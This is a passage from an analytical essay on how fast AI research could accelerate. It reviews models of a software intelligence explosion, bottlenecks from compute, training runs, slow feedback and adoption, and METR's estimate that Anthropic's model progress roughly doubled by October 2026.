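Research output has two limits. It can't exceed the total labour of people and AI. With fixed chips and a fixed staff, this total eventually grows in line with efficiency, as A^η. Research output also can't exceed the ceiling from the previous formula, and putting the second equation into that formula shows that the ceiling grows as A^(μ/(1 − σ)). Acceleration can therefore continue only if both limits rise fast enough:

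1. λη > β, so that the supply of AI labour grows fast enough.
2. λμ/(1 − σ) > β, so that the tasks left to people shrink fast enough.

Tadepalli proves that these conditions are also sufficient, because in the long run research output grows as fast as the slower-growing of the two limits. Dividing both conditions by β gives two returns, each of which must exceed 1. The efficiency returns, λη/β, are the r of the simpler models applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles.

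The second condition can fail alone. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so research output has to double every time A doubles for growth to keep its pace. Suppose also that doubling A makes AI labour 2.8 times as plentiful but raises the ceiling by a factor of only 1.7. The developer then gets more and more AI researchers, but they increasingly wait for people. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to dominate its cost.

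Suppose instead that the tasks left to people shrink quickly, but each doubling of A multiplies AI labour by only 1.7. AI can then do nearly everything, but its labour grows too slowly to keep up with research that becomes twice as hard with each doubling. Greater efficiency supplies more researchers, as population growth does in theories of economic growth.

If both conditions hold, progress keeps accelerating even though some tasks always remain that AI can't do. Each time the human share halves, the ceiling on research rises about sixfold, and the share can halve any number of times. A gradualist who accepts the model therefore has to argue that AI will acquire the remaining skills too slowly to sustain the acceleration, since the mere fact that some skills remain human doesn't stop it.

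### What recent data imply

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The staff of leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to an average of four estimates. In logarithms, the ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed.

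The four estimates behind that average differ widely. The most relevant one uses the falling price of getting a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. It gives a 3.2-fold improvement a year, and if Tadepalli had used it alone, the efficiency returns would be about 1.36. The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The other changes gave only a 2.6-fold improvement over the whole period. Using that estimate alone would put the returns at about 0.1.

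The capability returns are harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in 50 percent of attempts. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs.

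To turn longer horizons into a larger automated share, Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, and that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which longer tasks are rarer. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The resulting capability returns are 3.45. Every doubling of cumulative research divides the human share by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research elevenfold.

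Both returns are above 1 on these central figures, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The 95 percent intervals were 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns.

| Result | Share of simulated draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
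| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither condition met | 7% |

The 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different figure. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion.

A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of draws. In most draws, the supply of AI labour limited acceleration more than the tasks AI couldn't do, contrary to the usual argument about the hardest skills. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

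### Weaknesses of the calibration

The most serious omission is the computing power needed for experiments. The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it can't show what happens if millions of them have to wait for the same machines to test their ideas.

The capability returns depend heavily on assuming that task lengths follow a regular distribution. Of the 96 tasks whose completion times Tadepalli measured, only 15 took longer than four hours and the longest took 18.5 hours, so applying the model to research projects that last for months is a long extrapolation. The returns also depend on where the fit starts, and would fall from 3.45 to about 1.4 if it used tasks longer than one hour rather than four.

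The returns would still be above 1, and they also stay at about 1.35 if the substitution elasticity is set to zero with the original fit. If both pessimistic changes are right, the returns fall to about 0.5 and the capability condition fails. The result is therefore fairly robust within the model. The model is the weaker point, because it treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard.

Some short tasks may be very hard for AI, such as judging which of two odd results deserves a month of work. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, clear goals and little outside context, while real research is messier. The automated share of research could rise smoothly for years, then stop rising when the remaining tasks are ones that longer time horizons don't help with.

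If that happened, progress would eventually stop accelerating, but this might not happen soon enough to prevent a fast takeoff. Suppose that people always have to do 2 percent of research tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, research can reach about 23,000 times the human level, so the human tasks would hardly matter until well after progress had become very fast. With no substitution between tasks, the ceiling is 50 times the human level. Many gradualists would regard even a fiftyfold speed-up as the scenario they were arguing against.

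Some omissions also make the model too cautious. If AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as more efficient at that task, although good choices might improve everything that follows. In Tadepalli's equations, people always keep at least one task, so the equations can't describe what would happen if AI took over the last one.

The main limitation of these conditions for estimating the length of takeoff is that they concern whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run, not how soon it becomes fast. In the model, returns of 1.07 mean that each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 percent, so the growth rate would take about 14 of these doublings to become twice as high. Starting from the recent pace of progress, and with no duplicated effort, this would take about eight years. It would qualify as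 a software intelligence explosion, but people might not notice it for quite some time.

A developer with millions of AI researchers might start at a much faster pace, and a takeoff could then be over before anyone could tell whether the returns were slightly above or below 1. Toby Ord's work on generation times suggests that the time needed to train each new model could also matter more than either condition.

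### Weak links in the wider economy

Many economists expect the hardest tasks to restrain growth for much longer. In a paper on AI and economic growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as perhaps the next phase of the automation that began with steam and electricity. Their model allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that still require people can prevent it.

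In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how long this could take. They find that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved much faster at their tasks than people have at theirs. But if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to the fast-improving machines, as the first column of the earlier table would suggest.

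Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas, which produce further automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates for decades without anything like a fast takeoff. They describe their figures as preliminary.

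Their assumptions about weak links are much like Tadepalli's, and in both models the tasks people still do can hold back everything else. The forecasts differ mainly because the remaining human tasks shrink at very different speeds. In Tadepalli's central calibration, better software alone removes more than two thirds of the remaining human share of AI research every year. That is far faster than anything in economic history, which consists mostly of factories, farms and offices, where a business may have to replace its buildings and machinery before it can automate a task. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers and can often test a change within hours.

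These considerations make AI research a poor match for the historical average, though they don't show that Tadepalli's rate is right. They also suggest that both forecasts could be roughly correct. AI research could accelerate sharply while cooking, building and nursing changed slowly, and total output would then grow much less than AI's abilities. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the effect of AI on any field of research depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are, and all three could easily differ between software and cancer research.

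Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) respond to the economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* with a model of several research sectors that help one another. For instance, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research. These loops can offset diminishing returns even if no single sector could sustain explosive growth alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

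The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, which is the step gradualists doubt. But Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This is close to Tadepalli's second condition, so the two sides still disagree about how fast AI will take over those tasks, which someone could measure.

Outsiders can't yet measure well how much the remaining human work limits AI research. Chan and colleagues note that there is no empirical data on which research tasks are likely to stay hard for AI, or on how much those tasks would slow progress. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check whether the human share is shrinking evenly or whether the same few tasks remain hard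 to automate.

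## What could keep the pace slow?

Even a developer with unlimited research labour would have to test its ideas on a limited number of chips and wait for its models to train. It couldn't quickly tell whether a model had learned some skills, and customers would take time to use the results. Takeoff could therefore be slow even with millions of AI researchers.

### Computing power for experiments

A researcher who thinks of a better design for a neural network usually has to train one to find out whether it works. A shortage of chips would hold back millions of AI researchers less if they could use extra labour in place of some experiments. A careful researcher might pick the three most informative tests out of thirty, or work out the answer on paper. But if only a large test can answer the question, extra care won't help much.

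In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research staff. They used 27 company-years of data on staff, pay and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and a software intelligence explosion is possible so long as research doesn't get harder too quickly. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits how much research any number of workers can do. An explosion would then require research to get easier as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

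Whitfill and Wu's method relies on prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily replace people with chips should have started using far more chips per employee. With an elasticity of 1, a company doubles its computing power per employee when the relative price of computing halves. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means the same price drop would lead it to use about six times as much.

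The second estimate counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw computing power. The result was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

A laboratory can appear to replace researchers with chips very easily or not at all, depending on whether we count computing power or tests. Suppose it has ten researchers and 100 units of computing power, and a useful test takes 10 units. It can run ten tests, one per researcher. Some years later, a unit costs a fifth as much, and the same ten researchers, on the same pay, have 10,000 units. Computing power per researcher has risen a hundredfold after a fivefold fall in price, so chips seem to replace people very easily. But the laboratory's models have grown too, and a useful test now takes 1,000 units. The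 laboratory still runs one test per researcher, although each test costs twenty times as much as before, so when we count tests, it hasn't substituted either for the other.

The disagreement is therefore about whether useful tests have to grow along with the largest models, and the data are too weak to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven others, cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments, nine times as much as the final training runs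 used. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect either result, but a ratio that changed over the decade would. The first estimate is also fragile, since a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89.

The later paper suggests better tests. A developer could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI labour instead of people could save money. An even cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected almost no gain from more researchers alone but a large gain from both, that would suggest that experiments limit the pace of research.

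Small experiments may already be informative enough. Chan and colleagues note that developers can extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and that more research could improve these extrapolations. They also note that cheap tests may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

### Can better judgement replace experiments?

More recently, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, using eight research problems on subjects such as preparing training data. Each model decided which experiments to run on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of computing, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best human attempts used 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to match them (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

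Among leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, while the computing power used to train large models has grown four- or fivefold a year. If the trend carried over to large-scale research, better choices could more than make up for tests that keep getting bigger.

It may not carry over to developers' own work, because scoring a result in these tasks usually takes less than ten minutes, and developers seldom have such a quick and reliable measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, the ratio fell by about half for both models they tried, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has also improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

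Two of their other tests bear more directly on whether thought can replace experiments. When Opus 5.0 had to think longer between experiments, it used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the uncertainty range is wide enough that the true gain could be zero. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they wouldn't close 90 percent of it until October 2030. These results suggest that AI labour can replace some experiments but is still a long way from replacing most of them.

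Chips may not be the main limit on today's automated researchers, at least in small projects. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that an AI agent's papers didn't consistently improve when it ran its experiments on much faster chips. The average score from one automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study attributes the lack of improvement to poor experiment design. Failed experiments are a bigger problem in larger projects. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated system working on a model with 30 billion weights, about 240 times as many as in typical public demonstrations. A system can retry a failed experiment on a small model with little compute, but retrying becomes impractical when each attempt is a training run of several weeks.

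Developers can also buy more chips, but not quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year, which would make it nearly five times as large after two years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build the computing power. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

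Research has to compete with customers for the same chips. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and this trade-off came up in ten of the interviews as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. In *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert doubts that companies will act on such calculations, and suggests checking whether they give serving customers a much lower priority, as they would if research fed back strongly into future revenue.

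A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the search for one master algorithm as much as it would slow a project adding thousands of skills, and perhaps more, because testing whether a model can make pivot tables takes much less computing power than testing a new design for the whole network. Gradualists who expect a lack of chips to slow takeoff are therefore making a claim about AI research, and they need evidence for it beyond the evidence that skills accumulate piecemeal.

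### Training runs and other fixed delays

Suppose a developer produces a new model every six months. The main training run takes three months, and research, data preparation and testing take the other three. If AI did all the other work instantly, each model would still take three months, so the pace would only double. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, uses the law to describe a future in which automation spreads but AI research still advances at a manageable pace.

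The table shows how many times faster the developer could produce new models if it also shortened the training run.

| Time for all other work | Three-month run | One-month run | One-week run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 days | 1.8 | 4.6 | 11 |
| None | 2 | 6 | 26 |

Shortening only the training run, or only the rest of the work, doesn't speed up development much. A developer that cuts its training run to a week but still needs three months for everything else less than doubles its pace.

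The table counts models, though, and some are bigger improvements than others. Researchers can keep working while a model trains, so the next run can include everything they find in the meantime. If AI makes them ten times as productive, three months of research could improve the next model far more than six months does today. Training time still matters because the improved model can't help with research until its training ends.

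Developers have chosen to make training runs long. Runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI found that training time for the leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which let developers put more computing into each model. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach this length around 2027.

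If a developer shortens a training run from three months to one on the same chips, the run uses a third of the computing, so the software has to be three times as efficient to produce an equally good model. A recent estimate is that efficiency triples each year, so this gain would take a year, or about five weeks if research were ten times as fast. Faster progress would therefore make shorter runs practical sooner, but efficiency gains used to shorten a run aren't available to improve the model.

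Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this trade-off in a rough model that starts once AI does all of the research. It concludes that progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. If training runs initially last 100 days, it estimates that retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. With 30-day runs, the explosion takes about twice as long, and more than seven months. Takeoff could still be fast with these delays, though it would not happen within weeks.

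Developers can also improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, through practice or better tools. Chan and colleagues mention this as a way around long training runs but say it is unclear how far it can go. If the many-skills picture is right, it could go quite far, because a model that learns contract law and bus planning through practice doesn't need a new main run for each. It could gain thousands of skills between main runs. The six-month cycle would then limit how often developers can improve the foundation that all the skills share. A poor foundation might still make some skills impossible to learn.

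Experiments also have fixed delays. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent tests ideas for new network designs on shared computers. The agent edits the code in less than a minute and interprets a result in seconds, but training takes minutes to days, and the wait for a free machine is often even longer. An agent that thought ten times as fast would save almost no time, but it could save a lot by choosing better experiments and needing fewer of them in a row.

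Delays like these have little to do with how many skills make up competence. Even if competence came from a single discovery, no one could use that discovery until after a training run.

### Skills that need slow feedback

A chemist may wait weeks to learn that an experiment has failed, and the head of a ten-year project finds out very late whether the original plan was good. Judgements about people can be even harder to check, because a manager who rejects a job applicant may never find out how good the applicant would have been.

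At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants disagreed about how much this would hold AI back. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at most other things. Others pointed out that in many fields even the best experts can't find the answer by thinking alone. They have to try something and use the result to decide what to try next. Simulations and automated laboratories can shorten this process, but nobody knows how many fields they will work in.

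Extra copies of an AI speed up learning only up to a point. Suppose a skill takes five rounds of trial and error to learn, and each round lasts a year. A million copies can try a million approaches in the first year, which may teach them enough to skip a later round. Otherwise they still need five years. If each round took a day, they would finish within a week.

A related objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought is sceptical of this objection in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, partly because better software includes methods that learn the same thing from less data. A harder problem arises above human level, where AI has no better human examples to copy and must produce its own. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning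 can already produce better-than-human data.

Slow feedback limits people too. A forty-year career has room for only eight consecutive five-year projects, and many people never find out why theirs failed. To outperform people, AI may not need to be especially good at predicting how a project will turn out. It could also study records of thousands of past projects before starting its first, although such records leave out much of what went wrong.

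Takeoff, as defined here, concerns cognitive work, such as deciding which experiment to run and what the result means. It doesn't require robots that can handle test tubes or lift patients. Much of the work in management, teaching, medicine and politics involves long projects and judgement about people, so AI that was poor at these wouldn't outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.

The length of takeoff depends on how many skills take years of feedback to learn, which nobody has counted. Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 skills need five years of feedback and AI learns the rest in eighteen months. AI then has 95 percent of the skills, which many people would count as nearly all, so the takeoff is fast. If 3,000 skills need five years, the takeoff is slow, even though AI has learned 70 percent of the skills in eighteen months.

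AI research gets much of its feedback quickly, so it could speed up even if work with slower feedback did not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for AI research to accelerate by itself. A software intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that is excellent at programming and mathematics but still mediocre at running a school, and the takeoff would be incomplete.

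Even within AI research, some results are easier to check than others. Researchers can usually tell easily whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but predicting whether a new network design will work at large scale is much harder. Suppose that AI development needs two processes that cost the same, and AI makes the easily checked one a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further progress on that process can barely reduce it. Development therefore speeds up only temporarily, which the paper calls a "growth spurt".

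The many-skills picture gives this limit some support, because if skills are largely separate, each one that is slow to learn may need its own feedback. If competence came from one general ability instead, an AI that had it might become a good judge of people after a few examples. But the many-skills picture doesn't imply that the feedback takes years. That depends on how long reactions, projects and careers last, and on whether AI can find a substitute for waiting.

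### Human and organisational change

Some of the best-known sceptics of rapid change expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but its effects on society to arrive more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. They also take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research.

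Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues give. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat this barrier as permanent, and they ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but still normal technologies.

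There is good evidence that AI's effects can lag behind its abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. They may be underestimating what better models will do, but the gap between what AI can do and what firms get from it is large. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, also accept that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

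Suppose AI becomes better than doctors at every cognitive part of medicine within a year, and hospitals then take fifteen years to reorganise around it. Patients would see gradual change even though takeoff was fast. A gradualist who correctly predicted the slow change in hospitals would be wrong to infer that developing the AI would also take fifteen years.

Slow adoption can hold back capabilities indirectly. Revenue pays for chips, so a developer whose customers are slow to change may have to build fewer data centres. This effect is weak at present because investors finance much of the spending in the expectation of future revenue, but they could lose patience. Slow adoption also limits what AI can learn from experience. If hospitals and schools don't use it for long projects and difficult decisions about people, it will get less of the feedback it needs to learn to do them well.

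Staff at AI developers also have to change how they work before AI can speed up their research. They probably adapt faster than hospital staff, since they know their own models' weaknesses and can train the models on the tasks they want done. In July 2025, one employee at the workshop Toner and colleagues describe was already using AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made himself.

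The obstacles to adoption would be much the same if AI's competence came from a single insight. Drugs would still need trials, and schools would still have to retrain teachers. Piecemeal progress might make adoption somewhat easier to manage, because employers could adjust to a few new abilities at a time, but this would help them little if a hundred new abilities arrived every week.

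## Is AI research speeding up while AI skills remain uneven?

METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on the question, but it is hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

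### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try them. The team also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which matters because a model can help with research long before the public gets it.

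Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. The team said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

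The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed give figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The estimated speedup also depends on when the faster trend began. In Anthropic's own estimates from the spring of 2026, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times as fast) if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.3 times as fast) if it started one model later, with Opus 4.6. Over a few months, one unusually good model can look like a new trend.

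METR had more evidence by the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models make that much harder to believe, because their scores continue the steeper trend.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do. Anthropic may also have been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case some of the acceleration is Anthropic catching up.

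Anthropic had reached a similar estimate privately. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

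The central estimate of about two seems reasonable, though the published data alone would also fit a much smaller one. Anyone confident of a doubling is relying largely on METR's judgement of evidence that the public can't see.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training runs wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI became the main one.

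One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. But another said that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of automated research appeared earlier, argues that 80 percent is too high. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the computing power in the training runs of finished models, which is what METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

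software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If labour and computing both double, software progress doubles too. Doubling labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast and doubling computing alone 1.37 times, so labour contributes 55 percent of the gain in proportional terms. If METR's 80 percent includes both, the part due to AI's labour is only about 44 percent. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

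A software intelligence explosion has to keep going with hardware fixed, so an acceleration that needs a growing supply of computing for experiments is weaker evidence that one is coming. This is true even if AI also caused the purchase of the chips by making them more useful, which would help explain why Anthropic sped up.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same assessment. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the redacted material. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

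Researchers improve only the software, and larger training runs contribute the rest of the progress. If each used to contribute half and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

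Second, software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour about 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, which raises the labour required. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is therefore that AI has sped up research labour about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work in every calendar day.

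Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

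In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times from AI tools, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work.

### What eight times as much code implies

Counting code is a way to measure productivity without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this increase might mean for research.

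Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on it and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, research output is then

Y = C^0.5 × N^0.5

where C is the amount of code and N is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, designing experiments and talking to colleagues. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, Y rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa calls this researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.8 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast.

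Kwa found that the result hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, because the amount of code that people choose to write is itself informative. The table shows three cases with different elasticities of substitution between code and other work, each with eight times as much code.

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
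|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers spend less time on it. They could still produce eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. In the last row, code is a good substitute and researchers spend most of their day on it, so a much smaller speed-up can explain the same eightfold increase.

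If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, there would be no reason to produce more than twice as much of it, because researchers who stopped coding entirely could at most double their other work. The eightfold rise in code therefore seems to rule out a strict bottleneck, but only if people write code because the research needs it.

That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4. Kwa then gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, using a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code.

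People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Some of the extra code at Anthropic probably went into products rather than research. Writing code with AI is also fun, so researchers may do more of it than is useful.

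Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has almost no value, the real increase is about 2.7-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6.

Kwa's reply to the objection that AI writes wordier code is fairly persuasive. In late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Within two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level, though the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. Wordiness therefore can't explain most of the growth since late 2025, but the extra code could still be code that nobody needed. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

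Kwa's figure of 2.5 is much lower than Cotra's tenfold. Putting it into Cotra's first two steps makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is near the bottom of METR's range. However, Kwa's figure is for the spring and covers only help with coding. Either AI became much more useful between spring and October, including for work other than coding, or METR's central estimate is somewhat high, and both could easily be true.

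### Which research tasks can AI do?

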